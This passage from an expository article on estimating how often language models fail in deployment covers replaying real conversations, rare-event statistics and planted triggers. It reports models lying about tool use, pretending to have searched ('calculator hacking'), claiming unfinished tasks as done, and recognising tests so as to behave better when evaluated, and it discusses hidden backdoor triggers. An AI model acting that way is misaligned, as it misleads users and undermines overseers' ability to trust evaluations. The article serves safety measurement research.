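r_D ≤ M × r_T,

because no prompt can contribute more than M times as much to the deployment rate as it does to the test rate.

Suppose 300,000 clean tests support a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, but they left out a kind of prompt that makes up 1 percent of real use. Even if the tests match the other 99 percent perfectly, the distance is 1 percent and the ceiling rises to 0.001 + 1 = 1.001 percent, or about 1 in 100. Just 300 clean tests drawn from real use would have supported practically the same ceiling. The multiplying inequality gives no ceiling here, because T(x) is zero for the missing prompts and M is infinite. The model probably won't fail on every missing prompt, but if it fails on a tenth of them, its overall failure rate is at least 100 times the tested ceiling.

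Multiplying works better than adding when the tests include every kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions. If a kind makes up 1 percent of use but only 0.1 percent of the tests, and no other kind is more underrepresented, M is 10 and the ceiling rises to 1 in 10,000. With the adding inequality, the ceiling would be almost 1 in 100.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the ratio to systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where engineers can list the classes of event that the system must handle. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them from one of the five classes of event. If real events occur in the same proportions as the tests, the 95 percent ceiling is 1 in 1,000. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of real events instead of 0.2 percent, M is 51 and the ceiling rises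 to about 1 in 20. An exact calculation gives 1 in 25, because six clean tests show only that the system fails on at most 39 percent of events in that class, and 39 percent of 10.2 percent is 4 percent.

Adding tests of the neglected class is an easy remedy. Another 300 lower the ceiling to about 1 in 450, and 300 more for every class restore a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, even if any class's share is ten percentage points higher than expected. But this requires a list of classes, which free text lacks, and the tests within each class must still resemble the real events in it.

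Testers can't simply measure the distance either, because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Two random samples of conversations would have hardly any long texts in common, whether they came from the same service or from two very different ones, so counting shared texts wouldn't reveal the distance. Testers can sort the texts into kinds and compare the shares, but this gives only a minimum for the distance, since the prompts may also differ within each kind.

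Ben-David and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between test inputs and real ones by counting only the differences that a limited family of classifiers can detect. Testers can estimate this distance from samples by training a classifier from that family to tell the two apart. The worse it does, the smaller the distance. But a small distance protects only against failures that follow patterns simple enough for that family to detect, and there is no obvious reason why a language model's failures should follow such patterns.

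### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid much of this problem by taking the test prompts from real use in the first place. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this before releasing a new model. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
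2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

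Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

The sample omitted a lot of real use. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, the business version of ChatGPT, conversations with file attachments, the coding agent Codex, and all use through other companies' software. If the excluded conversations make up a share w of all use, the overall failure rate could be higher than the measured one by as much as w. The check after release had the same exclusions, so a good match there is no evidence about the excluded conversations.

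The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task, plus signs that the model thinks it is in a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply in both the replayed and the real conversations, so a failure it always misses would be absent from both counts and wouldn't show up as a forecasting error.

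The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts". These are real prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave, so they don't represent typical use.

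Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13. The 13 cases come from three releases and include only harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four of the cases concern GPT-5.4. Replay got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two right. The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases, and replay was right in all five. If each method had been equally likely to be right in those five cases, the chance of that result would be 1 in 32.

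Three of those five cases were in the extremism category. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than 1.5, replay was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine. The evidence favours replay for detecting large changes, but 13 cases are too few to show how large its advantage is.

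Replay can also forecast the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, and even a rough forecast would get most of that difference right.

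A tougher baseline is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this baseline, but the results did not support that prediction. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. Neither the March forecasts nor the April ones, as originally registered, showed a statistically significant advantage.

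These are some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

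Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which a forecast that assumed constant rates could not have done. It also predicted that the rate of invented facts would halve, but the rate rose.

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

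Williams and colleagues note that replay beat the constant-rate assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer learns which categories fall in which group only after the release. Selecting the large changes also favours replay, because the constant-rate assumption must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them.

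Replay did better against rates estimated from the challenging prompts, winning in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they advise against treating this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003 percent of real conversations. They derived this threshold from the sample of 700,000. A behaviour with a frequency of 0.00286 percent should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5 percent, provided that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

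The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but there is little evidence that it would have detected one. A retrospective audit of replayed GPT-5.1 conversations did find calculator hacking, the only new kind the researchers knew of across these releases, but it was fairly common in that model. The threshold is also high for a popular product, since a behaviour just below it would occur more than 28,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

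### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users now send different prompts, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and on those of GPT-5.2. Any gap between GPT-5.4's replayed and actual behaviour on its own conversations must come from the replay environment or chance, while any gap between the two replays must come from the change in conversations.

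The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that ran the model in testing and the software in the live product, and they have since corrected it. Tools such as web search are a harder problem to fix because their results change from day to day.

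A test can miss part of the input space even if its prompts are perfectly representative. When a model uses a browser to answer, the browser's responses are also inputs, and calculator hacking depends on how the model uses the browser.

A developer can look for this kind of error before a release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself and comparing the results with its known record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of it was consistent with chance. The check can't detect errors that arise only from something the new model does differently, such as using a tool that the old one ignored.

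The same system card shows how easily the final step of the method can fail. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the forecasts with what happened. It said it would prioritize making such comparisons possible in future.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Recognisable test prompts would then be unrepresentative of real use, even if they covered the right subjects in the right proportions.

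Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
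|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ranges cover six groups of traditional tests, from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to elicit deception from a model. The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations that it misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

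These figures also give a minimum for the total variation distance. The copy classified at least 98.9 percent of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 93 percentage points. At that distance, the adding inequality allows almost any failure rate in deployment, however good the test results. The gap between replay and real use was only 0.26 points, but the true distance could be larger because another detector might find differences that this one missed.

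The experiment also left out one possible clue, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that it would not have written them.

Safety tests have become harder to interpret because models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and lists awareness of evaluation among the limits of its alignment results. Apollo Research tested the model independently. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, Apollo said the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

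### Whether outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders who want to check its forecasts need a public substitute. The main candidate is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the models' records in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. WildChat is therefore a useful but rough guide to behavior in ordinary chat, and a weak basis for choosing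 between two models.

Some errors are much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar comparison with five models and found that 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider estimates 10 cases in 100,000, the real rate would therefore usually be between about 1 and 110. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with tools and longer tasks as in the others. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting.

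Graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the dishonesty categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. One might expect this, since that failure is defined by what the model left unsaid.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that both rankings might mostly reflect common faults such as inventing facts or complying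 too readily. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat therefore lets outsiders make rough forecasts for ordinary chat, but they can't verify OpenAI's forecasts, because the real rates in all of these comparisons came from private data. For other companies' models, the size of the error is unknown. WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT models, so they might predict the behaviour of those models' successors better than the behaviour of a competitor's model. Other developers could show how large the error is for their own products by publishing the same comparison.

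### What old conversations cannot contain

Users learn what a model can't do and stop asking for it. If GPT-5.2 usually fails at planning a complicated laboratory experiment, few of its conversations will include such requests, so a test that replays those conversations will include few as well. Once a better model succeeds, the requests may become common in real use while remaining rare in the test. Each percentage point of real use they account for can raise the failure rate by up to one percentage point.

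A larger sample of old conversations can't reveal the uses that a new model will create. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen kinds of conversation doesn't include them either, because it applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. Changing prompts had a small effect in OpenAI's study, but this is limited reassurance because GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues themselves say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in what a model can do.

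Replay also changes only the last reply in each conversation. Suppose a new model flatters users more than the old one. After ten flattering replies, a user might be discussing a plan that the old model would have talked them out of earlier, but the replay starts from the old model's ten replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. That result may hold for their 20 categories but not for harms that build up slowly.

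Users keep changing after a model's release. The researchers found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions probably explain part of this. They had drawn prompts from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think that the most recent conversations might have worked better. Neither sample could include prompts that arise from a later news event, a new tool, or a trick for getting around the model's safeguards that later spreads online. A prompt absent from a million old conversations can become common within days if people discover that it works.

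Replaying past conversations can miss very rare requests even if nothing changes. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and the grader would have to recognise the failure among 30 million replies.

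## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Replaying enough conversations to catch a one-in-ten-million failure takes a lot of compute. Since 2024, researchers have tried to estimate such failure rates from far fewer tests. Most of their methods measure how close a model comes to failing, instead of recording only whether it fails.

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million makes the model fail every time, or that every prompt makes it fail once in a million answers. The rule of three gives the same upper bound in both cases. But a tester who keeps repeating the same 1,000 prompts will almost certainly never see a failure in the first case, though they eventually will in the second.

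Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began this line of research in 2024 with ARC, an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. They tried to estimate how often a random prompt would make a model output one particular token. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had one answer and a rare output could come only from a rare prompt. Most later work studies rare answers, which arise because deployed models choose tokens partly at random.

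### How likely one prompt is to cause a failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model produces a specified behaviour in a single response to that prompt. The failure rate in deployment is the average of these probabilities over the distribution of prompts the model receives there.

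An elicitation probability gives much more information than a single pass or fail. A model that passes one test on each of two prompts could have an elicitation probability of 1 in 50 on the first and 1 in 10²⁰ on the second, and the two results would look the same. Sampling 100 answers to each prompt would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one failure on the first.

If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the tester can calculate its probability in one run of the model, without sampling. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. If a sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 1 percent each, its elicitation probability is 10⁻²⁰, which is far too low to observe by sampling. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their tests. However, it leaves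 out the many other wordings in which a model can give the same harmful information.

A model that answers a request safely once can still answer it harmfully when sampled again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

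With this many answers, the grader's false alarms matter. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests, even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure of 17.9 percent suggests that the real false-alarm rate was much lower, since a rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to account for all of it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

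Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a small set of prompts and use the highest ones to forecast the highest in a much larger set. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it into a score, s = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier prompt.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test prompts scored at least that high. For 1,000 prompts, this share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
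4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The share of prompts that score above s is the survival function, S(s). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect the logarithm of S(s) to fall in a straight line as s rises. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent scores has a distribution from one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the survival function shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm is a line. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel family is the right one for a given set of prompts.

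The fitted line is

log S(s) = a × s + b,

where a is negative. One prompt in n scores above the value at which S(s) = 1/n. There, −log n = a × s + b, so the forecast score is

s = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−s)). Jones and colleagues print the score as −(log n − b)/a, which appears to contain a sign error, because it doesn't follow from their own equation for the line.

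Here is an invented example. A model passes 1,000 tests, but the riskiest prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the tenth riskiest has one of 10⁻¹². Their scores are −2.914 and −3.319, and the logarithms of their shares are −6.908 and −4.605. A line through just these two points, which keeps the arithmetic short, has a = −5.679 and b = −23.45. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so

s = −(11.51 − 23.45)/(−5.679) = −2.10,

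which converts to a probability of about 1 in 3,600. (With the printed sign, the forecast would be 99.8 percent.) The pattern is easier to see in powers of ten, because each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent by 1.5:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 215,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1 million | 1 in 235 |
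| 10 million | 1 in 38 |

If the line continued indefinitely, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 40 million, and the riskiest 0.001 percent of prompts would cause about 85 percent of the failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure would show only that the rate is likely below 1 in 330. The gap between the two figures comes entirely from the extra measurements and the assumption that the line continues.

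To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for safety, and the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

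The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of these errors would hardly matter, since no decision depends on whether a probability is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻²⁵.

The forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were correct to within a factor of ten. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of the harmful information, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average.

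None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. A company that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses a day would have to extrapolate by six.

### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

The forecasts above need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and measuring a small one by sampling can take a very long time. Importance sampling can speed this up. The tester samples answers from a comparison model that fails often, then corrects for how rarely the original model would have given those answers.

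Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and q(y) the probability that the comparison model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is then

sum of p(y) × h(y) = sum of q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y),

because q(y) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over the comparison model's answers, in which each failure counts with the weight p(y)/q(y). The tester can calculate this weight from the two models' token probabilities.

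Suppose a prompt has two failing answers, A and B:

| Answer | Original model | Comparison model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006% | 50% | 0.00012 |
| B | 0.004% | 20% | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 30% | not needed |

A typical sample of 100 answers from the comparison model contains A 50 times and B 20 times. The estimate is (50 × 0.00012 + 20 × 0.0002)/100 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. A sample of 100 answers from the original model would almost certainly include no failures.

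Angell and colleagues made their comparison models by altering the original model's internal activity so that it refused less often. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't do it with most commercial models. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

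They could check these estimates only against 10,000 direct samples per request, and they left out requests whose samples contained no failures. The comparison is therefore good evidence for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The method also produced estimates that were too small to check this way, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4.

An accurate estimate for one prompt can be a very poor guide to how often the same request, worded differently, gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but many changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original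 wording and 28 percent with the riskiest rewording. If users chose among the 25 rewordings equally often, that one alone would bring the average to at least 1.1 percent, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to predict risks across prompts. They reliably predicted the highest risk among 70 percent of the reworded requests from the other 30 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so the 30 percent included other versions of nearly every request in the 70 percent.

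### Other ways to reach rare failures

Building a good comparison model can require examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by rewarding the comparison model during training for getting closer to the failure. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one group of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. These are the best-verified results for such small probabilities, but they come from small models, and many of the events were as simple as the appearance of certain tokens. With 128 samples per estimate, 5 percent of the estimates for the rarest events were wrong by more than a factor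 of about 16.

Pernice and Aranguri use the less safe model differently in their method, Logit Path Extrapolation. They blend its token probabilities with the original model's in varying proportions and measure how often each blend fails. If a half-and-half blend fails 10 percent of the time and a blend with three quarters of the original model fails 1 percent of the time, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.1 percent for the original. They found that Qwen 3 4B's failure rates followed such lines, but warn that the pattern is only empirical and may not hold elsewhere. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to identify which prompts would produce a failure within 100,000 answers. This required only sorting prompts into riskier and safer ones, which is easier than estimating each prompt's failure probability accurately.

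*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a framework that needs no comparison model. It repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep changes that bring the text closer to the rare event. It then reweights the results, much as in importance sampling. Dorman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could detect with the same amount of generated text. They also calculated confidence intervals, but caution that these need careful interpretation and that the estimates for the rarest texts are probably right only to an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events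 rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physical simulations. The original model generates all the text. Suppose it has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn harmful. The program replaces those two with 50 copies in total, which share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It thins the other 98 down to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100 answers, and the program repeats the copying and thinning several times. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the weights of the answers that end up harmful.

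This estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes it erratic. In one test, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while a grouping based only on how toxic the text already looked was less than half as efficient. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples for each method, Liu and colleagues' average estimates were 14 to 26 percent off, compared with 31 to 129 percent for Angell and colleagues' method.

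Only one of the recent methods gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search through a model's possible answers to one prompt and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability of a harmful answer can't be lower than this sum if the grader is right about those answers. For one harmful request to a small Llama model, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of generated tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

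A guaranteed minimum for the probability of a harmful answer can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. To guarantee a maximum in the same way, the search would have to find harmless answers that together account for nearly all of the probability, and a model spreads its probability over far too many answers for that.

| Method | What it gives | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast of the highest risk among many prompts | None |
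| Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | Estimate for one prompt | Right on average, but one run can be far off |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Estimate for one prompt | None |
| Dorman and colleagues | Estimate with an approximate interval | Approaches the truth with enough sampling |
| Liu and colleagues | Estimate for one prompt | Right on average, but one run can be far off |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Minimum for one prompt | Certain, if the grader is right |
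| Direct random sampling | Upper confidence bound | Holds at the stated confidence, such as 95% |

### When the tail changes shape

Of these methods, only direct sampling gives an upper bound on the failure rate that holds at a stated confidence without assuming a pattern in the failures. The others estimate lower failure rates by assuming that cases they can't measure resemble the ones they can.

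Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but they note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. If risky prompts became ten times as common after release, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts in the invented example would be as risky as the riskiest of a million had been before, and its elicitation probability would be 1 in 235 instead of 1 in 3,600. Their test requests also came from a model instructed to seek harmful information. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in such a dataset more than how one model's answers vary in a given situation.

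The forecasts also depend on a few extreme measurements. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had by chance been at 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁸, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 1 in 240, about 15 times the original forecast. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

A line that fits the measurements well may not hold beyond them. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few metres. Someone who measured only the warm water above it could fit a line closely to those readings and still predict the temperature at the bottom badly.

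Importance sampling depends instead on a comparison model that fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the comparison model in the earlier example gave answer B only 0.01 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. The weight of B would then be 0.4. In 99 out of 100 runs of 100 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00006, which is 40 percent too low. In the remaining run, B appears and the estimate is about 40 times the true value. The average over many runs is still correct, but a tester who does one run will almost certainly get an underestimate. The results would not reveal the error, because every failure in the sample would be an A with the same small weight.

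Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It can also arise after testing, if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold at which a story counted as toxic and reused their existing samples. The importance-sampling estimate was 58 percent too low, because the comparison model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1 to 14 percent.

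Searching for rare prompts instead of rare answers has a similar weakness. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited Wu and Hilton's problem and noted that search-based methods often find no triggering prompt for the rarest outputs, and so estimate a probability of exactly zero. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity avoid this, but the leading one tended to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error would do more harm. For a catastrophic failure, a false zero is clearly worse than an overestimate.

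### A trigger that leaves no trace

Suppose the model in the invented example also has a separate fault. One prompt in a million contains an unusual combination of words that makes it fail every time, for reasons unrelated to its other failures. The share of prompts that score above s is now

S(s) = 0.999999 × S₀(s) + 0.000001,

where S₀ is the survival function without the fault. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9 percent chance of not containing the combination. The ten highest scores are then exactly what they would have been without the fault, so the tester fits the same line and makes the same forecast. That forecast implies about 26 failures in a billion uses, but the model will fail about 1,026 times.

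Extreme value theory still holds here, but it describes large enough samples, and 1,000 prompts are too few to reach the part of the tail where the fault dominates. Sampling more answers to the same prompts wouldn't help, with or without a less safe comparison model, because none of those prompts contains the trigger. The thermostat's fault at 25.5 °C poses the same problem, because readings of 25.4 and 25.6 °C have an elicitation probability of zero.

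Testing can pick up signs of a fault like this only if prompts that resemble the trigger are also somewhat riskier than usual. A search can then move step by step towards the trigger. ARC gives the extreme example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, where such a search fails. This hash is a scrambled code designed so that nobody can recover the input from it. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but anyone who knows how the program works can estimate the probability of getting that code by treating the codes as random.

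Isolated routes to failure also exist among a model's possible answers. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found an odd token that the model was very unlikely to generate, but that led to a harmful answer when it did. Direct sampling would practically never have found this token, but their search followed the ten or twenty most likely tokens at each step, however improbable some of them were.

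Triggers in prompts are harder to find, because a tester can't list the possible prompts in order of probability and someone may have planted a trigger on purpose. If similar prompts show no sign of the trigger, a tester using random prompts is again limited by the rule of three and would need millions of them.

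## Searching for the inputs most likely to cause failure

An average failure rate describes users who aren't trying to make the model fail. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, as in the earlier example, causes about 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a billion prompts daily. The trigger always causes a failure, so if someone posts it online and 100,000 people a day try it once each, the same model will fail about 101,000 times a day.

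A prompt that works only occasionally is nearly as useful to a hostile user as one that always works, because the user can keep sending it until it succeeds. Such a user cares about the highest elicitation probability they can find, which training doesn't directly control. Hilton (2024) pointed out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods improve average performance but don't give good guarantees about the worst case.

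### How a search differs from a random draw

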